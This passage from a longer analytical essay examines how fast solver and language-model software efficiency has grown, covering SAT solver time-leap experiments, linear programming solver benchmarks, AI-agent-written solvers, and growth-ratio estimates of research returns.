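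| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas on average, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Each group solved 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

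In the other two combinations, old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas, and new solvers on the new one solved 191. Better software therefore added 41 formulas on the 1999 computer but 111 on the 2019 one. MapleSat19, which won a solver contest in 2019, did worse on the old computer than siege did on the new one. The researchers suspect that developers had tuned it to modern hardware. As with chess engines, part of the progress in software came from making better use of bigger computers.

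The choice of formulas also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues used a set other researchers had drawn from contests in 2009 and 2012. They rejected older collections as too easy and many recent formulas as too large for the 1999 computer. These choices made the experiment possible, but they excluded some problems on which new solvers might have had the greatest advantage.

### How a near tie became a two-year doubling

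Erdil and colleagues needed a growth rate for software efficiency, but the experiment does not provide one. They started from the conclusion that algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware, treated the two as equal, and used the two-year doubling of Moore's law for both. This gives efficiency growth of about 0.35 a year, or a 1,400-fold rise over the period they chose, 1997 to 2018.

The weak step is the use of Moore's law. If the teams were roughly equal, the gain from software was roughly equal to the difference in speed between the two computers. But Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, and these solvers use one processor core at a time, so they cannot benefit from all the extra transistors. The 2019 processor ran at up to 3 GHz, only 6.4 times the clock speed of the old one. To match the 1,000-fold gain that Moore's law implies over twenty years, it would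 have had to do about 160 times as much work in each clock cycle.

Suppose instead that the new computer ran a solver 32 times as fast, which is five doublings in twenty years. Software efficiency would then have doubled every four years, and the growth-ratio estimate of r would be half as large. But "at least as much" sets a minimum, and the new solvers had a bigger advantage on the new computer. The true rate of progress could therefore be higher or lower than the study's.

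### Why formulas solved do not convert into speed

Extra speed adds a fairly predictable number of rating points to a chess engine, but how many more formulas it lets a SAT solver solve depends heavily on the solver. Siege solved 56 more formulas on the 2019 computer than on the 1999 one, while Grasp solved only 3 more. If the new computer was 32 times as fast, each doubling of speed added an average of about 11 formulas for siege and 0.6 for Grasp.

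On the old computer, Glucose solved 33 more formulas than Grasp. If each doubling of computer speed added as many solved formulas as it did for siege, matching this lead would take three doublings, or a computer eight times faster. At Grasp's rate it would take 55 doublings, which is absurd.

Running times vary enormously between formulas, so the gain from a faster computer depends on which formulas are tested. A slightly faster computer will greatly help a solver that just misses the time limit on twenty formulas, but it won't help one that would need a million years for each. The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the problem. Green and colleagues give the example of formulas built from "exclusive or" constraints, each of which specifies whether an odd or even number of its variables must be true. CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for these formulas, but a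 method from linear algebra solves them in polynomial time. A fixed set of 200 formulas also cannot show much more progress once solvers can solve 195 of them.

The SAT Competition, which researchers have held in most years since 2002, ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, and scored 2,265. The 73 unsolved formulas account for about 80% of that score. If the winner had solved the same 327 formulas twice as fast, its score would have improved by only about 10%.

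Results from different years are not comparable either, because the organisers change the formulas, so a lower count does not mean that solvers got worse. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the latest competition, reports that the main track's winner solved 276 formulas. In the same competition, a parallel solver solved 300 formulas with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds for each, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. If both runs used the same formulas, the second solved one more with five times as much computing.

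### The estimate of r

The OpenAlex count of SAT authors grew by about 0.083 a year, so the growth ratio of Erdil and colleagues is

r = 0.347 / 0.083 ≈ 4.17

Their Bayesian estimate, again updated on a single growth rate, has a median of 3.54 and a 90% credible interval from 1.28 to 6.90. The whole interval is above 1, unlike the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

The estimated r for SAT solvers is high because the number of authors grew slowly, rising less than sixfold from 1997 to 2018. Efficiency in computer vision grew more than twice as fast as in SAT solving, but the number of authors grew almost eight times as fast, so the estimated r for vision is only 1.44. The table shows how the growth ratio changes with other assumptions about effort and progress.

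| Annual growth of research effort | r, efficiency doubling every 2 years | r, efficiency doubling every 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 8.3% (authors) | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 0.7 |

As in reinforcement learning, slow growth in effort makes the estimate of r sensitive to how fast efficiency was growing at the start of the period. Clause learning was just spreading then, so progress may have been unusually fast. If efficiency was growing at twice its average rate in 1997, the exact solution of the Jones law with λ = 1 gives an r of 2.6 instead of 4.17.

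The Bayesian estimate of λ is another reason for caution. Its median is 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than quadruples the rate of progress. Such a high λ is hard to believe, since researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. The interval runs from 0.39 to 11.3, so the data hardly constrain λ, but one would expect a high median if the author count missed much of the growth in effort.

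### Do authors capture the real effort?

People missing from the author count affect r only if their number grew at a different rate from the number of authors. Suppose uncounted work in industry was a tenth as large as the counted effort in 1997 and as large as the counted effort by 2018. Total effort would then have grown by about 11% a year, and r would be 3.1. Uncounted work in industry would have had to grow far more than this to bring r down to 1.

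Some industrial work certainly goes uncounted. Amazon's staff have run the SAT Competition's parallel and cloud tracks and debugged entrants' solvers. Codel and colleagues report that this support was not sustainable and that the organisers dropped the cloud track in 2025 because it was too demanding. Entrants also do work that a count of research papers may miss. Under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, each team in the main track must supply 20 new test formulas, publish its code and write a short description of its solver.

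However, the author count probably includes many people who only apply solvers to their own problems. The core of the field is small. In 2025 the main competition had 26 sequential solvers, and the top three all had "Kissat" in their names, after a solver by Armin Biere and colleagues. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) records an award to Biere for open-source code that formed the basis of many winning solvers. If the number of people improving these core programs grew by only 4% a year, r would be about twice the published growth ratio. A better count of human effort could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

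### Solvers that AI agents write

The estimate covers a period before large language models could write solvers. AI now does part of the research, so a count of human authors no longer measures the same thing.

The first attempts to improve SAT solvers with language models changed small parts of existing programs. AutoSAT (Sun and colleagues) used language models to rewrite a solver's rules for guiding its search. It beat the older solver MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of formulas and Kissat on 4. SATLUTION, described in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), used AI agents to edit whole solvers containing tens of thousands of lines of code. The agents started from five solvers in the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one agent planned changes and another wrote the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers before timing it on the 400 formulas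 from 2024.

After 70 cycles, the researchers ran the best solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which the agents had not seen. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas, compared with 334 and 331 for the competition's first- and second-placed solvers on the same computers. Progress was fastest in the first five to ten cycles and then slowed, as the Jones law predicts when research input is constant and β is above zero, though one run is weak evidence.

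People still contributed a great deal. Yu and colleagues wrote the initial rules and the testing system, and the five starting solvers contained decades of human work. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the initial rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 made the solver much worse. Each full test took about an hour on 800 processor nodes, so 70 cycles would need roughly 56,000 node-hours of computing. Counting the paper's four authors measures none of these inputs.

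Yu and colleagues describe the 2025 winners as human-designed. However, Green and colleagues report that the developers of the top solver, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used language models to improve it. The official results list seven human authors for that solver, so an author list is weak evidence of whether AI did some of the work. The organisers have since responded to the use of AI in the SAT Competition's 2026 rules, *Competition Tracks*, which put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories and make them ineligible for the regular prizes.

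Agents can now also write solvers from scratch. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent-written solver for a related class of logical problems. It solved nearly as many test problems as mature solvers, though only for one kind of problem. Producing proofs that a separate program could check still required a lot of human guidance.

Green and colleagues asked agents to write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of formulas. The agents saw 80% of the formulas in each family, and the researchers tested the solvers on the rest. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting rows, without a long search. Each solver took an average of an hour and a half and $37 to produce.

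The specialised solvers reduced the PAR-2 score by a factor of 12 compared with the best of four recent competition winners for each family, or by a factor of 5 when including the time needed to check the answers. These are geometric means over very uneven results. The gain was about 323,000-fold for one family, but the specialised solvers did worse than the competition winners on about a third of families. The researchers also built a general-purpose solver from over a hundred early specialised solvers, and it won what they call the SAT track of the 2026 competition, presumably in one of the AI categories.

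The agents found no fundamentally new algorithms. They chose suitable methods from the published literature and implemented them efficiently for each family. This still counts as progress in software efficiency, and the growth-ratio method would attribute it to human authors. If efficiency rose fivefold in a year while the number of authors grew by 8.3%, the ratio for that year would be 19.

To avoid this, a researcher would have to include the agents' work in the research input, and it is unclear how to measure that work. Green and colleagues spent about $25,000 on language models, which would pay for two months of one researcher's work at $150,000 a year. But the project produced 567 final solvers, three for each family. If a programmer would have needed a week to write each one, the agents did about 11 years of work, or 65 times the estimate based on spending.

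## Linear programming

While a SAT solver searches for any combination of values that satisfies a formula, a linear programming solver searches for the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints. The constraints and the goal must be linear, so no variable is squared or multiplied by another.

Suppose a workshop earns $30 on each table and $20 on each chair. A table takes two hours of sawing and one of painting, and a chair takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 hours for sawing and 80 for painting. If it makes x tables and y chairs, the linear program is

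maximise 30x + 20y

subject to 2x + y ≤ 100, x + y ≤ 80, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

On a graph, the possible plans form a four-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (50, 0), (20, 60) and (0, 80). The plans at these corners earn $0, $1,500, $1,800 and $1,600. Because profit is linear, no other plan can earn more than the best corner plan, so the workshop should make 20 tables and 60 chairs.

George Dantzig introduced linear programming in 1947. *Linear Programming A Historical View* (Bixby, 2022) reports that the first problem, with 9 constraints and 77 variables, took 120 person-days. Solvers now regularly handle problems with millions of constraints and variables for users such as airlines and energy companies.

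### Simplex, interior-point and first-order methods

Dantzig's simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges of the shape, improving the plan as it goes. In the example it might go from (0, 0) to (50, 0) and then to (20, 60), where it stops because both neighbouring corners are worse. Large problems have far too many corners to check, so the running time depends heavily on the rule for choosing the next edge. Bixby reports timings for an airline problem with 4,420 constraints on a single computer. One version of the simplex method took 27,765 seconds. The dual simplex method, which works on a version of the problem where variables and constraints swap roles, took 273 seconds with a better rule for choosing edges.

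Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, go through the middle of the shape. They add a term to the goal that heavily penalises plans close to the boundary. In the example, the solver would maximise

30x + 20y + μ [ln(100 − 2x − y) + ln(80 − x − y) + ln x + ln y]

and gradually reduce μ towards zero, which lets the plan approach the best corner. Each step involves solving a large system of linear equations, but a few dozen steps are often enough.

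First-order methods avoid solving those systems. One such method puts a price on each scarce resource, then alternates between adjusting the prices and the plan. If the current plan needs 110 hours of sawing, the price of sawing rises, and the plan shifts towards products that earn more than their resources cost. In the example, the prices settle at $10 an hour for both sawing and painting, so a table's resources cost $30 and a chair's $20. The solver may need many thousands of steps, but each step mainly multiplies a table of numbers by a list of numbers. These methods reach a rough answer quickly but take much longer to reach a very precise one.

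### Twenty years of solvers on one computer

The estimate of r for linear programming relies on a comparison by Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. They ran old and new commercial solvers on the same modern eight-core computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. The old solvers were CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK, in versions from 2000 to 2003. The new ones were versions of the same three from 2017 to 2020, plus Gurobi and COPT. For each problem, the researchers compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one.

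Their 60 linear programs came from public benchmarks, simplified versions of integer programs, and three models of energy systems. They left out problems that an old solver finished in under 10 seconds or a new one in under a second. Both groups solved 56 of the 60 within a day, and on these the new solvers were about nine times as fast on average.

To measure hardware progress, Koch and colleagues ran old software on the modern computer and on an 870 MHz Pentium III. CPLEX 7's interior-point method ran 21 times as fast on the modern machine, averaged over 33 problems. They also timed CPLEX's simplex code for network problems, which had apparently not changed between versions 7 and 12.10. Version 7 took an average of 1,146 seconds on the Pentium III and 55.6 seconds on the modern computer, where version 12.10 took 55.8 seconds. From these tests they estimated a hardware gain of about 20-fold,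 which makes the total gain from hardware and software about 180-fold.

The ninefold software gain includes some adaptation to new hardware, as in the time leap experiment with SAT solvers. The new solvers could use all eight cores and plenty of memory, while the old ones mostly ran on one core and could use at most 4 gigabytes. The gain might have been smaller on a computer from 2001. The comparison also favours the new solvers because the fastest of five programs tends to beat the fastest of three, even if no individual program has improved.

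The researchers also tested integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These are much harder, because a solver usually has to search through many possibilities and solve a linear program for each. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast on the 105 problems that both old and new solvers solved. But no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems in the newest collection within a day, while the new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on those 149. The measured gain on this collection ranged from 37-fold to 8,125-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems.

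A single efficiency factor suits linear programming better than integer programming because, with few exceptions, the old solvers could eventually solve the same linear programs as the new ones. Koch and colleagues say the average ninefold improvement understates progress on very large problems. For example, a problem with 29 million variables took 139 days to solve in 2009 and 16.5 hours about ten years later, though on a much larger computer.

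### From a ninefold gain to a doubling time

If efficiency doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(20/T) in twenty years. Setting this equal to 9 gives

T = 20 / log₂ 9 = 20 / 3.17 ≈ 6.3 years

which is log growth of ln 9 / 20, or 11% a year. The OpenAlex count of authors on linear programming grew by about 7.3% a year, so the growth ratio is

r = 0.110 / 0.073 ≈ 1.51

Erdil and colleagues date the ninefold gain to 1998–2018, but no solver in the comparison is older than 2000, and most of the new ones date from 2019 or 2020. If the gain took 19 years, from 2001 to 2020, efficiency grew by 11.6% a year, and r would be 1.59 with the estimate of growth in authors unchanged. Counting from the last old solver (2003) to the latest new ones (2020) gives an r of 1.78. The error in the dates therefore has little effect on r, unless the number of authors grew at a very different rate in the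 correct period.

### Faster progress before 2004

Choosing a different decade has a much larger effect. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind CPLEX, measured the progress made since the late 1980s. In one test, he ran successive versions of CPLEX on the same computer to solve a production-planning problem with about 400,000 constraints. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. For 1988 to 2004, Bixby puts the gain from algorithms at 3,300-fold and the gain from computers at 1,600-fold.

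He finds no significant improvement in algorithms from 2004 to about 2015, then a roughly threefold gain in simplex methods on large problems by 2022. The table converts these results into growth ratios, assuming that the number of authors grew by 7.3% a year throughout. The figure for 1997–2001 comes from earlier work by Bixby that Koch and colleagues cite.

| Period | Software gain | Annual log growth | Growth-ratio estimate of r |
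|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2004 | 3,300 times | 51% | 7.0 |
| 1997–2001 | 2.3 times | 21% | 2.9 |
| About 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues, treated as 20 years) | 9 times | 11% | 1.5 |
| 2004 to about 2015 | none | 0% | 0 |
| About 2015–2022, large problems | 3 times | 16% | 2.2 |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of problems. The average gain between 1997 and 2001 was 2.3-fold across 677 problems, but more than 20-fold on those with over 500,000 constraints. The 3,300-fold figure also compares one early method with the best of three later ones. But differences in measurement are unlikely to explain all of the slowdown after 2004.

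Bixby had a commercial interest in showing progress, so his report of a decade with none is more credible. Hernandez and Brown raise the same concern about a 21-year record of solver performance compiled by Gurobi's chief executive. They describe the gains as steady and faster than Moore's law. That record probably looks steadier than Bixby's because it includes integer programming, where progress continued. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that integer programming software became 780,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2015, or 57% a year in log terms. Koch and colleagues found a 50-fold gain, which is only 20% a year, so estimates for integer programming also depend on the period and problems chosen.

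### The estimate of r

Erdil and colleagues estimate r from the single growth rate of 11% a year. Their median estimate is 1.08, with a 90% credible interval from 0.25 to 3.10. The upper quartile is 1.51, the same as the growth ratio, so under their model r has about a 75% chance of being below that ratio. It has a little over a 50% chance of exceeding 1.

The median is lower than the growth ratio partly because the number of authors rose only 4.3-fold in twenty years, so r again depends heavily on the unknown starting rate of progress. With λ = 1, the exact solution for r is 0.87 if the starting rate was twice the average, and about 9 if it was half the average. The prior therefore pulls the estimate towards its median of 1, and its time scale also makes slow progress look partly like diminishing returns. A value of 1.08 fits a field whose efficiency growth fell from about 16% a year to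 9%.

Bixby's earlier measurements make such a slowdown plausible. They also allow a rough check that does not require a guess about the starting rate. Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, reviewed progress since 1987, and Koch and colleagues quote his conclusion that algorithms had become about a thousand times as fast. Combining this with the ninefold gain gives efficiencies of 1 in 1987, 1,000 in 2001 and 9,000 in 2020. If the number of authors grew by 7.3% a year throughout and λ = 1, cumulative effort was 5.7 times as large by 2020 as by 2001. The exact solution then requires

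(9,000^β − 1) / (1,000^β − 1) = 5.7

which gives a β of 0.79 and an r of about 1.3. With λ = 0.5, r is about 0.9. Using only Bixby's figures for 1988, 2004 and 2022, with λ = 1, r is about 0.7. All three results are far below the growth ratio for the whole period since the late 1980s, which is almost 4. They fit the published median well, although they depend on an assumed growth rate for authors before 1998.

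The author count is probably the weakest part of the estimate. Engineers at a few companies wrote the fastest solvers, and Bixby recalls that in 1987 and 1988 he had "zero success" getting funding for research on solving linear programs. In slides about their study, Koch and colleagues note very little progress in open-source solvers, which academic researchers are more likely to publish about. The growth ratio for the ninefold gain would be 3.7 if the effort that improved commercial solvers grew by 3% a year, and 0.7 if it grew by 15%.

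### Solvers for graphics processors

According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors in 2020. These chips do thousands of similar calculations at once, which suits dense tables of numbers. But linear programs are usually sparse (each constraint involves only a few of the variables), and the simplex method has to take its steps one after another.

First-order methods suit graphics processors much better, because they rely on multiplying a table by a list of numbers, which splits easily into parallel pieces. In 2021, David Applegate and colleagues at Google introduced PDLP, a first-order solver that ran on ordinary processors. Other researchers then wrote versions for graphics processors, such as cuPDLP, and several commercial solvers have added similar methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites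 this work as evidence that progress in solving linear programs continues.

It is hard to say how much of the resulting gain is software progress. Consider these invented running times for one large problem:

| Method | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| First-order | 200 seconds | 10 seconds |

The new method is half as fast as the old one on the ordinary processor but ten times as fast on the graphics processor. If the change took five years and the number of authors grew by 7.3% a year, the growth ratio would be −1.9 on the ordinary processor and 6.3 on the graphics processor. Giving equal weight to changing the software first and changing the hardware first, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for computer vision, yields a software gain of 2.2-fold and a ratio of 2.2.

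Koch and colleagues ran old solvers on a modern computer, so under their convention the whole tenfold gain would count as software progress. That is reasonable for a user who already owns a graphics processor. But the new method would have been little use without such chips, and the author count leaves out the engineers who designed the chips. An r that includes this gain would be too high for predicting how fast software would improve if hardware did not.

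The gain also depends on how precise the answer must be. A first-order method may finish quickly if small violations of the constraints are acceptable, but it can lose its advantage if the user needs an exact corner of the feasible region. A fair comparison therefore has to set the required precision first.

### The strongly polynomial algorithm of 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming and disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes finding such an algorithm and settling the conjecture as the two big open problems in optimisation. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists both results among a wave of AI-driven results across mathematics.

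An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but only if "size" includes the number of digits in the data. If the workshop's profit per table were $30.0000001 instead of $30, the ellipsoid method might need more steps, even with the same number of products and constraints. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, regardless of the number of digits.

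This settles a basic question about the difficulty of linear programming, but it does not necessarily make existing solvers faster. Commercial solvers normally store each number with about 16 digits, so they rarely handle the very long numbers for which the new guarantee matters most. A polynomial limit can also be enormous. If the number of steps grew as the eighth power of the number of constraints, a problem with 1,000 constraints could take 10²⁴ steps, or over 30,000 years at a trillion steps a second.

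The ellipsoid method has a theoretical guarantee that the dual simplex method lacks. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no version of the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily in practice, despite serious attempts. Researchers got excellent results with the dual simplex method. In the March 2026 talk *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts said that the simplex method is much faster than theory can explain.

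OpenAI's other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, but it has little bearing on the programs people use. The conjecture stated that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners of a polytope, the many-dimensional version of the workshop's four-sided shape. Because the conjecture is false, a simplex method that only moves from corner to corner cannot always finish in polynomial time. But Huiberts reports that the smallest polytope in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. Real solvers also shift the constraints slightly as they work. Programmers had been doing this for a long time before Huiberts and colleagues helped explain it by proving, ahead of OpenAI's result, that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

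Theory has sometimes led to faster solvers. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 paper on interior-point methods gave a polynomial-time guarantee, and Bixby credits these methods with transforming solver performance in the 1990s. The 2026 algorithm could have a similar effect after years of engineering, but until then it adds nothing to A. By contrast, Koch and colleagues found a ninefold gain over a period in which they saw little theoretical progress.

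An r based on solver speed measures the returns to making solvers faster, which is only part of what linear programming researchers do. The author count includes theorists who spent years looking for a strongly polynomial algorithm, even though finding one would not have changed the output measure. If the theorists' share of authors rose, the growth ratio for practical work is higher than 1.51.

Counting discoveries instead of measuring speed would give the new algorithm some weight, but it is unclear how much. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model as of October 2026, groups 73 papers on theoretical computer science into 40 families, so counting papers gives almost twice the total that counting families does. The research input is also uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*,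 reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch result took or how much people guided the model.

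## Language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Developers first train it on general text (pre-training), then teach it to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). Koch and colleagues measured progress in linear programming by running twenty-year-old solvers on a modern computer, but few researchers can afford to retrain the leading language models of the past. Companies also often keep their training compute secret. Most estimates of software efficiency therefore rely on incomplete records of finished models.

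### How researchers measure efficiency

As in computer vision, researchers measure software efficiency by the training compute needed for a given performance. One measure of performance is the loss, which shows how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4%. Losses are hard to compare between models that learned from different text, so many researchers use scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning instead.

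Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in February 2026. Some studies fit a line through the compute that successive models needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and others use a statistical model, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for vision. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (90% interval 2 to 22 months), so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year (log growth of 1.04).

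Ho also lists later estimates by Aaron Scher, by Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, and by a second team that included Ho:

| Study | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Ho's second team, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Ho's second team, 2025, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 times |
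| Ho's second team, 2025, least squares | 20 times | 7 to 40 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The main difficulty is a shortage of data. A model is useful for these estimates only if its training compute is known and its test scores are comparable with those of much older models. Tests stop being informative once most models score near the top. A trend line fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year.

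Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given date. Ho concedes that correcting this assumption, as Whitfill proposes, could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

Most of the estimates capture little of the progress in post-training, because companies publish few figures for the compute it uses. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. That would add a lot to the total for that year, but it is weak evidence about the rate in other years.

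Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can exaggerate progress. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, which makes it about 33 times as efficient if one ignores the compute used to train the larger model. Companies may also train their models to do well on popular tests without improving them as much for other uses.

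Ho's best guess for pre-training and post-training together is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho says this guess might change from day to day. Some independent evidence supports at least the lower part of the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much pre-training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts this improvement to a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

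### Ho and Whitfill's two estimates of r

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. For the first, they counted OpenAlex papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning", then applied the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest of the three.

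Papers miss much of the work on leading models, so for the second estimate Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. They combined the two as

I = K^ε L^(1−ε)

where K is compute, L is the number of staff, and ε (epsilon) is the weight on compute. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rate of the combined input:

g_I = ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L

OpenAI's spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year in log terms, and its staff by about 0.85. To find ε, Ho and Whitfill assumed competitive markets, in which the weight on each input equals its share of spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute made up 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their pay in company shares and other research costs, raises the figure to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill took the average, 67%, so

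g_I = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

They put the growth of software efficiency at 1.1 a year, which is a threefold annual gain, so the growth-ratio estimate is

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

This value of r is slightly below the threshold of 1 for self-improving software. A tenfold annual gain is 2.3 in log terms and gives an r of 2.0. The table shows r for other rates, including both ends of Ho's 80% interval.

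| Efficiency gain per year | Log growth | r, with OpenAI's input growth of 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 6 times | 1.79 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.0 |
| 50 times | 3.91 | 3.4 |

Compute's share has little effect on r by comparison. With a threefold annual gain, r is 0.99 if the share is 59% and 0.93 if it is 75%.

Choosing a row is hard because the periods don't match. The best-known estimate, a threefold improvement each year, describes pre-training from 2012 to 2023, while the input figures begin in late 2022. Ho thinks progress may have sped up as post-training became more important. A rate above three may therefore suit the later period better, but the tenfold figure is a guess. OpenAI also benefits from outside research, and its own inputs probably grew faster than those of the whole field, so a broader measure of effort would raise r.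 All the values in the table assume that compute keeps growing alongside staff.

Better records from AI companies would help measure the returns to research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how fast their software efficiency grows and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems. Spending on running AI systems has become important because AI now does some of the labour, which staff numbers don't include. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

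### Gains that grow with training scale

A tenfold gain every year would make software a million times as efficient in six years. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart but do not look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested improvements made the modern design 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including published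 estimates for better data and other changes they could not test brought the total to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had found between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the difference may come from the size of the training runs. Suppose that, after subtracting the part of the loss that no model can avoid, the old and new designs follow

old loss = k₁ C^(−a)

new loss = k₂ C^(−b)

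where C is training compute. To match the new design, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

gain = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the new design's advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found such a difference. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower, harder level. They then extrapolated the trends to about 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the typical training compute of notable models in 2023:

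| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making large models too big for the amount of text they learned from. That mistake mattered little in small models. The first two changes together account for 88% of the total gain in log terms. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger than this total, and the difference may come from better data, untested innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

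This weakens the link between software efficiency and new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers with the same design but increasing training compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models, the efficiency of these transformers relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year without any new invention. Their efficiency does not rise at all relative to an earlier transformer whose advantage does not depend on scale. The growth rate of A therefore depends on which old design the researcher uses for comparison.

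The Jones law has no term for gains that come from running an old idea at a larger scale. The growth-ratio method attributes these gains to research done at the time, even if the idea is years old. A rise of 63% a year is 0.49 in log terms. If this effect added that much to the rates that Ho and Whitfill used, r would fall from 0.96 to 0.53 with a threefold annual gain, and from 2.0 to 1.6 with a tenfold one. These corrected values are only illustrative, because few people still compare new models with LSTMs.

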